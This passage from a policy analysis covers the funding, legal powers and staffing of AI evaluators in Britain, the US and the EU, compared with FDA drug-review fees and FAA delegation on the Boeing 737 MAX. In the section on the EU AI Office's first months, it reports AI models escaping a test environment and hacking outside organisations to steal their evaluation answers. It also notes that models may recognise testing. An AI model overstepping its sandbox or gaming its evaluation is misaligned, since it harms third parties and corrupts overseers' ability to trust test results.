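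The centre shows some signs of greater prominence. In September the White House tried to have new models tested in the US before AISI got them, which suggests that it cares about the tests. More money has not followed yet, since the $27 million request came before the new arrangement. OpenAI has also called for more funding for the centre, which may be because it wants a credible tester or because it expects a lenient one. A published finding against an OpenAI model would help to show which.

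### A basis in law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

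Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre needed, and he hoped to have a better figure before the full House considered the bill. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because once the centre reaches it, it can't use a larger budget to hire more of the staff it most needs.

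The bill still had to pass the House and the Senate after the committee's vote. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis and limit state AI laws. Those limits are more contentious than the centre, so combining them could delay a measure that no committee member opposed.

Even if the bill becomes law and authorises $20 million, Congress must still appropriate the money, usually year by year. The sum is also less than the administration requested for 2027 alone. If the cost of evaluation rose by a hypothetical 20% a year, $20 million in 2032 would buy what $8 million buys in 2027.

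The size of a budget is therefore different from its durability, or how confidently an institution can expect the money to continue. AISI's allocation runs to 2030, whereas the American centre has had a temporary loan and now a stopgap law. The Commerce Department could raise the centre's budget without waiting for Congress, but a later Secretary could reverse the increase just as easily. NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible, so increasing the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible part.

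Durable funding also buys more work. Suppose two centres each receive $63 million over three years, budget it all for staff at $350,000 a head, and start with every post filled. As in the earlier example of staff turnover, filling a new post takes six months, and the recruit then works at half speed for another six.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady budget | $21 million | $21 million | $21 million | $63 million |
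| Years of work | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Uneven budget | $10.5 million | $42 million | $10.5 million | $63 million |
| Years of work | 30 | 52.5 | 30 | 112.5 |

The centre with the uneven budget gets 37.5% less work from its staff. In the second year it creates 90 posts, each yielding only a quarter of a year's work, and it has to cut them all just as the recruits become fully productive. It saves nearly $16 million on empty posts and could spend that on contractors, but they would take much of what they learned with them when they left.

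A legal basis might not have prevented the other troubles of 2026. Unless the law said otherwise, the administration could still dismiss a director after four days or hold back a report. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation, without details that would help an attacker, and to tell the relevant committees whenever an official blocks one. Neither requirement would need a larger appropriation.

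## The European AI Office

AISI and the American centre test models by agreement with developers, but the European AI Office has the legal power to demand access to them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. If a lack of legal power is the main reason public evaluators fall behind, the AI Office should do better than the other two.

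The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

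### What the law allows

The powers come from four articles of the Act, and the Commission would normally use them in this order.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | None beyond its supervisory role |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
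| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, a committee of member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then requests access, it must state its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

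An evaluation can also unlock a further power. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows an order to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An Office without enough staff to evaluate a model therefore could not issue that order either. The clause on restricting or recalling a model has no such condition. If a developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

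ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing information or access under the 3% maximum fine, though Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% maximum is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that by hiding a model's abilities might risk the fine, so losing the European market is probably the stronger threat.

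All four powers took effect on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they take effect in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay hardly affects the most advanced models, because developers replace them so often.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives evaluators broad access to models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also specify the connection speed and make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluation, which stops the developer from learning the test items and training the next model on them. A model may still recognise that it is being tested.

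Under the Act, a developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and evidence that the model is dangerous might not be enough.

A developer might also escape the rules by not selling a model in Europe. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, for example, the Commission would have had a weaker claim to it than to a model on general sale. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model, the developer would have to break either American or European law.

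In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The draft gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. Christoph noted in May that the draft did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The changes took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. In return, the Commission must give the Office "adequate" staff, money and technical resources, according to a European Parliament summary, though what counts as adequate is open to dispute.

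### The first four months

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers a "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

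AI models had hacked outside organisations during testing, which gave the Office an obvious subject to ask about. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

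On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The companies had volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

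By early December the Commission had announced no evaluations under Article 92, orders for access, measures under Article 93 or fines. The Office may have settled its concerns in private, since the Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice", or it may have lacked the staff for an evaluation.

The AI Office issued no fines in its first four months with full powers, which is a normal pace for the Commission. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of getting powers over large online platforms, but fined no platform in the first year. But AI develops faster than that. In the Office's first four months with full powers, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI published tests of both, although it had no power to demand them.

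The legal power may still be useful as a threat. Before August, OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic agreed to give access to Mythos only in June, after the Commission had sought it for months, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A spokesman had warned that the Commission would, if necessary, make sure it got access once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the warning changed Anthropic's mind, but a developer that refuses now risks a fine.

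### Staff, pay and outside contracts

The Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so it had at least 20 or so technical people, while AISI has over a hundred. The Next Web gave a slightly lower figure of 36 for the safety unit in July, but Virkkunen's is official.

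The Office has repeatedly hired more slowly than it planned. Virkkunen (2025) wrote in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission was aiming for 202 full-time staff by the end of 2025. The Office was still about 60 people short months after that deadline. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the head of the safety unit started only in December 2025, a year and a half after the Office opened. The Office also had no lead scientific adviser until 2026.

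McNeil reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The two figures may include some of the same posts. Some of the recruits will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, who are needed for enforcement but do not test models.

Low pay makes it harder for the Office to recruit. Its job adverts in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's range for researchers that year was more than 50% higher at both ends, although EU staff pay little tax. The Office hires only EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality. The Office also takes several months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least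 two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

The new posts are also temporary. Contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Even if nobody leaves early, the team must replace an average of a sixth of its members each year. If all 40 recruits start in 2027, they will reach the limit in 2033, and the Office will lose most of their knowledge at once unless it staggers the contracts or finds them permanent jobs.

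Transformer puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. This is less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, and the Office has to cover much more than evaluation. It can buy some outside capacity, and in July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of work on the systemic risks of general-purpose models, as Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. That sum would pay for at most eight thorough audits, and perhaps less than one, at the $1.3 million to $12.4 million per model implied by Stein and colleagues' survey.

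Members of the European Parliament from several parties have complained that the Office has too few resources for its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the size of the current safety unit, though some staff elsewhere in the Office also supervise these models.

### Does the Office depend on the companies?

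The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* claims that the Office has to get much of its expertise from the companies it supervises. It says this is because the companies are more competent, not because of any conspiracy, but it gives no evidence.

The claim that the Office hires too many people from AI companies looks exaggerated. Of three early technical recruits named by Transformer, one came from Google, one from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and one from AISI. The head of the safety unit had spent two decades in digital policy. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but the Office's pay suggests that it has trouble attracting people from AI companies.

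A recruit from an AI developer also brings knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, such as which results a company tends to leave out of its reports. But such recruits may go easy on former colleagues or hope to return to the industry. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the Office's posts, but a six-year limit on employment gives staff a reason to think about their next job.

Independent experts may also have ties to developers. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, staff or resources, but a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might leave too few experts, because people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by working with them, often under an agreement with the developer. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts,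 which would let it vet them before it urgently needs one.

The claim is stronger if "expertise" includes information. Developers know how they trained a model, which tests they ran and which ones they abandoned. The Office has to get most of this information from them, whoever it hires.

### Checking a developer's tests or repeating them

The Act relies on developers to do most of the testing. Developers must evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. A developer that signs the code tests its own model for systemic risks, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and gives the Office a report on the model. Twenty-seven companies had signed by September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta had not signed by May 2026. Companies that do not sign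 must show that they comply another way, and can expect more requests for information.

This arrangement moves much of the cost of evaluation to the developers, including the cost of replacing saturated tests. The Office can then check a developer's evaluation by examining the evidence or repeat it by testing the model again. Stein and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how much these two options differ in cost. The table assumes that all 40 people in the safety unit spend all their time on this work.

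| Type of review | Months of work per model | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence and managing the project | 5–25 | 19–96 |
| The same, plus all four kinds of testing | 45–425 | 1–11 |

The Office could therefore check every important model but repeat the full tests for only a few. To check a model, it needs more than the developer's conclusions. It needs to know which version the developer tested, what tools and how much computing power the model had, and how many attempts it made, and it needs complete records of those attempts. If OpenAI's models had stolen the answers from Hugging Face without anyone noticing, their score would have looked like a success, and only the records would have shown how they got it.

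The Office can check a developer's grading without reading every record. If a developer has graded 10,000 attempts and 5% of the grades are wrong, an official who rereads a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 45%. A small sample will therefore probably reveal careless grading, but it may miss a few misgraded attempts that matter.

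An honest and accurate report can still mislead. Checking it can reveal weak elicitation, but not how much that affected the result. In the test described in the first section, which badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, a checker might have found every grade correct. The checker could have noticed that the model had poor tools, but would have had to run a new test to learn how much good tools would have helped.

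Repeating a developer's test gives the Office evidence that does not depend on the developer's work, but it requires access to the model, a secure place to run it, and staff who can build tests or adapt existing ones. An exact repetition would reproduce any flaw in the original design, so the Office learns more by varying the tools, the computing budget or the tasks. Even varied tests may produce the same misleading results the developer got if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

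With a small staff, the Office should check every report and repeat selected tests. Ten checks at 25 months of work each, the highest figure in the table, would take 250 of the unit's 480 months of work a year. The remaining 230 would cover at least two tests of the most laborious kind, or up to 23 of the least laborious. If developers cannot predict which tests the Office will repeat, they have a reason to do all of them properly.

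The Office could repeat more tests if it did not have to build them all. AISI's Inspect software is free, and the EU is developing shared evaluation methods with Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and other members of an international network. The Office would still need people to run shared tests and interpret the results, and it has found those people the hardest to hire.

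## Drug review in the United States and funding by user fees

Governments fund AISI, the American centre and the European AI Office with public money. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, gets most of its money for reviewing new drugs from the companies that want to sell them. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it, and since 1992 most companies have had to pay a user fee when they apply. Companies run the clinical trials, and FDA staff check the results. The fees have paid for a large and lasting increase in the number of these staff.

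### The backlog and the bargain of 1992

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Its critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and 70% of new medicines reached patients abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that wants fast reviews, but KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* also reports long reviews, averaging 33 months in 1991.

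The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patients' groups. Companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would use them to hire reviewers and decide on nine out of ten applications by a set date. The FDA first had 12 months from the date of application for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that improves significantly on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to 10 months. Instead of approving a drug, the FDA can decide to send the company a letter listing what is wrong. The company can fix the problems and apply again, so a drug may take much longer than 10 months to reach patients.

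The companies had a clear financial reason to agree. A drug that will sell $365 million a year, for example, brings in $1 million a day. At today's fee of $4.6 million, the company earns back the fee if the extra reviewers save it five days.

The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and a set of "performance goals" meant to ensure the money goes into faster reviews (Holland & Knight, 2026). Because the law expires, companies have some assurance that they will not keep paying for slow reviews. Congress also required that the fees add to taxpayer funding for drug review rather than replace it.

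### How the FDA sets the fees

The FDA calculates the fee for a drug application from the total it is allowed to raise in fees. Its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows the steps.

| Step | Amount, in millions |
|---|---|
| Base amount in the law | $1,434.38 |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | $72.17 |
| Hiring and keeping specialists | $4.00 |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| Extra posts agreed at the last renewal | $4.86 |
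| Other costs agreed at the last renewal | $40.63 |
| Total | $1,556.04 |

The workload step matters most for an evaluator that wants to keep up. The FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and other tasks it will have, and uses staff time records to estimate how many people they will take. Managers then judge whether they could hire those people and put them to work, and the FDA converts the result into dollars. This makes the budget (B in the first section's growth condition) follow the cost of adequate evaluation (C) without a new vote in Congress. The step added nothing for 2026 because the FDA expected to cover any new staff from fees it was already going to collect.

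A fifth of the total comes from application fees. The FDA divided $311.2 million by the 66.5 full-fee applications it expected, which gave a fee of $4,682,003. The other four fifths come from annual fees on about 2,800 products on the market. For fiscal 2027, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a slightly lower application fee of $4,600,753 and an annual fee of $416,857. Applications that need no clinical data cost half as much. Most drugs for rare diseases pay no application fee, and a small company can ask for a waiver on its first drug.

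This split keeps the FDA's income steady. The number of full-fee applications fell from 82 in 2015 to 45 in 2022. If the FDA had relied only on application fees and had not raised them, its fee income would have fallen by 45%. Because application fees make up a fifth of the total, the same drop reduces it by only 9%. The law also requires the FDA to hold between 10 and 14 weeks' worth of fees in reserve. The American centre for AI testing has no such reserve and is waiting to hear whether its budget is $10 million or $27 million.

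### What the money bought

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the FDA's drug centre | 1,041 (1981) | 2,395 (2005) |
| Average review time | 33 months (1991) | 19 months (2001) |
| Median time to approval | | 12 months standard, 8 months priority (2026) |
| New medicines approved first in the US | 30% (1992) | about 70% (2026) |
| Share of review costs paid by fees | None | roughly 80–88% (2026) |
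| Fee per application with clinical data | None | $4.6 million (fiscal 2027) |

The share paid by fees is an estimate. The $1,556 million in fees for 2026 equals 88% of what drug review cost in 2024, or about 80% of the 2026 cost if costs have since risen by 5% a year, as they did in 2024. The current median times are longer than the deadlines partly because the clock for wholly new drugs now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

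The FDA spent $1,140 million on pay and benefits for drug review in 2024. At its average cost of $192,601 per post, that would cover about 5,900 people, forty times the technical staff that the Institute for Progress wants for the American AI centre. The FDA received 127 new applications that year, which works out to 46 person-years per application, although the same people also handled almost 5,000 meeting requests and followed nearly 12,000 drugs still in trials.

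Comparing 1991 with 2001 can't show how much of the faster review was due to the money, because the law brought in the money and the deadlines together. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) isolated the effect of the deadlines. It used all 1,034 new kinds of drug approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of a review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. The model held constant the number of staff at the drug centre and allowed for differences between the 50 largest companies.

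For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the law. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at month 12 after 1992 and moved to month 10 when Congress shortened the deadline. Hardly anything except the new deadline could have moved that peak. So the deadlines changed how the FDA worked, beyond the effect of having more staff. The study doesn't estimate how fast the FDA would have become with more staff but no deadlines.

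### Deadlines and the quality of reviews

The rush before the deadline may have led the FDA to approve dangerous drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline than among drugs approved at other times. The painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which left the market in 2004 and 2005, were both last-minute approvals, according to CTV News.

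The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its own data showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but too few to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready". Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

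Carpenter admitted the study contained mistakes the FDA had found, but said the FDA's records also had errors and the conclusion held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

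The 2011 study addressed the same question using data on 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, for instance, odds 6.9 times as high would mean that about 12% of the last-minute drugs were. Last-minute drugs also led to more safety alerts. The FDA or the makers took particular doses of them off the market somewhat more often too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

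The link between approval just before the deadline and later safety problems is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Risky drugs may simply take longer to review and so pile up at the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching last-minute drugs to similar ones, and by comparing them with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the law existed. The pattern remained. But officials have become better at detecting harm from drugs since then, which makes the comparison across decades less reliable, and drugs were not assigned to the last two months at random.

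Deadlines could plausibly lead to bad approvals by rushing reviewers. When government inspectors surveyed FDA staff in 2003, reviewers worried that they had too little time to debate applications and that they rushed the labels, which tell doctors about a drug's dangers, at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. The incentives favor speed, because a missed deadline is immediately visible and may cost the agency money, while a bad approval may take years to come to light and may never be traced to haste.

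This doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may have been positive. If ten useful drugs would each prevent 100 deaths a year, approving all of them 17 months sooner would prevent about 1,400 deaths. That would outweigh one rushed mistake that kills 1,000 people, but not one that kills 2,000. The sensible response is to keep the deadline but let reviewers take longer when a case is hard. The agreement proposed for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

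### Dependence on the companies that pay

Opponents of the 1992 law said it would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The dependence has grown. Fees now pay for about half of the FDA's total budget, which also covers food safety and its other work, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation.

However, the design of the fees gives the FDA little reason to favour any applicant. A company pays when it applies and gets no refund if the FDA turns the drug down. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* stresses that the fees go into a common pool and are not payment for a service. Companies also pay an annual fee for each approved product, but the law fixes the total that the FDA aims to collect, so more approvals lower the fee per product.

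The industry negotiates with the FDA over the agency's deadlines, while patients' and consumers' groups have less influence over the rules. FDA notes on its latest meetings with those groups show that they asked for sessions to explain the technical content, and asked whether the FDA would publish the changes to the law that it was recommending. The FDA agreed to consider it.

In return for their fees, drug companies pushed the FDA to review drugs faster, and faster review seems to have reduced safety somewhat. The evidence supports this concern, which is narrower than the charge that companies buy approvals. Patients' groups also pushed for faster review, and some later regretted it. The companies didn't always benefit either, since a company that has to withdraw a drug loses the drug's sales and much of the public's trust.

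### Empty posts and the next renewal

User fees have not protected the FDA from staffing cuts by the rest of the government. The agency lost many employees in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and that drug companies were finding it harder to deal with. The 2022 renewal of the fees was supposed to pay for 352 new employees over five years, so the vacancies are almost three times the planned expansion.

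The FDA expected to enter fiscal 2026 with about $300 million of unspent drug fees in reserve, so money was not the obstacle. Fees can fund a position, but an administration can still remove the person in it, and specialists may still doubt that the job will last.

The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner, and in August President Trump nominated Heidi Overton to replace him, but she was still awaiting confirmation in mid-November. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts now expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term. The FDA also appears to have shelved Makary's pilot scheme for especially fast reviews (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

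The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and the industry finished negotiating in May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed deal in August. It keeps the existing review times and adds outside assessments of how the FDA conducts its first review of an application (BIO's *What’s New in PDUFA VIII* (2026)). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first deal in thirty years to be shorter, cost less and involve less hiring than the one before.

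Congress still has to pass the renewal. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official doubts this will affect it. If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA could collect no new drug fees, and its ten-week reserve would run out around 10 December 2027. Ten weeks is a tight margin for an agency with thousands of reviewers, though the risk of a lapse also gives drug companies a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

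### What AI evaluation would need

Nobody may sell a drug without approval, but frontier AI developers face no such requirement. AISI relies on developers' cooperation. The European AI Office can order a model off the market, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one.

A government could charge AI developers a fee without requiring approval before release. If ten of them shared the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for the American centre, each would pay $8.4 million a year, less than the fees for two drug applications. But an approval requirement also gives companies a reason to support funding for the reviewer. A drug company whose product is waiting for review wants the FDA to have more reviewers, and will tell Congress so. An AI developer that can release its model without approval gains nothing from a better-staffed evaluator, except perhaps some credibility,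 and may lose a good deal if the evaluator finds a problem, so it would have good reason to argue for a smaller fee.

A fee paid by ten companies would also put the evaluator's independence at greater risk than one spread over 2,800 products. If one large developer left the country or challenged its bill in court, the evaluator could lose a tenth of its income.

Drug review also has an application, which starts the review period and describes a product that will stay the same. When a maker changes how it produces a drug, it notifies the FDA, which handled about 3,300 such notices in 2024. A licensing law could require AI developers to apply in the same way, and it could set a deadline for review. But a model can become more dangerous after release because someone else has built better tools for it, and nobody would file a notice of that change. Rushed approvals would also be harder to correct,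 because nobody can recall an open model the way the maker of Vioxx withdrew that drug from sale.

The hardest part of drug review to copy is how slowly its methods change. A reviewer who learned to judge a clinical trial in 1992 can still use most of that knowledge, and a trial of a blood-pressure drug does not become too easy as drugs improve. The FDA can therefore estimate next year's applications from a ten-year average, whereas AISI has existed for only three years. The cost of drug review rose by about 9% a year between 2022 and 2024, a period of high inflation. Staff growth of about 3.5% a year between 1981 and 2005 was enough to transform the FDA's drug centre.

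Suppose an AI evaluator were funded by a fee that rose 5% a year between five-yearly renewals, while the cost of adequate evaluation rose 20% a year. A fee that covered the full cost in the first year would cover 59% of it in the fifth, or less than 8% if the cost doubled every year. Copying the FDA's workload formula would help only if the formula counted the cost of replacing worn-out tests as well as the number of models, since that number might hardly change while each model became far more expensive to evaluate.

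## The Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and delegated checks

The US drug regulator employs thousands of people to check companies' evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American aircraft design before anyone can sell it in the United States, leaves most of this checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Delegation lets a small agency oversee a large and difficult industry, and an understaffed AI evaluator might be tempted to copy it.

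The best-documented failure of delegation is the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to determine whether it does. The FAA delegates part of this job to engineers at the manufacturer, who know the product best. The Department of Transportation traces the practice to the 1920s, and Congress has expanded it since. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

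The FAA's system for delegating checks changed in 2005, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, the FAA authorises a whole company, and an experienced company such as Boeing itself chooses and manages the engineers, who are often called designees. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists had fewer questions to answer.

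The FAA meant to delegate routine checks and keep the novel or dangerous ones for itself. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators after the second crash that doing all the work in-house would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). Elwell was defending delegation, so he had reason to compare it with the most expensive alternative. The FAA could instead have taken back only the riskiest checks. Elwell's figures work out to $180,000 per employee, so doubling the 45-person office that oversaw Boeing would have cost about $8 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $1.8 billion.

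### Forty-five people and 1,500 designees

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It reports that the FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, a ratio of 33 to one. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 of these Boeing employees for each FAA engineer. The office had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little safety certification experience.

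Other parts of the FAA also worked on the plane. Burleson (2019), testifying for the agency, said its engineers and test pilots had spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX over five years. At 2,000 hours per person a year, that equals 11 people working full time for all five years. That is a good deal of work, but the total does not show whether the FAA looked at the right things.

The FAA also delegated a larger share of the work to Boeing over time. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

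### The certification of MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading from this sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

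Boeing had already used a milder version on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supplying MCAS | At least two | One |
| Speeds at which it could act | High | High and low |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

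Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because if they stressed that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". One of the designees, who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests, approved the plan. Boeing objects that its team decided to keep the name MCAS, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that some of the material Boeing gave the FAA described MCAS as new.

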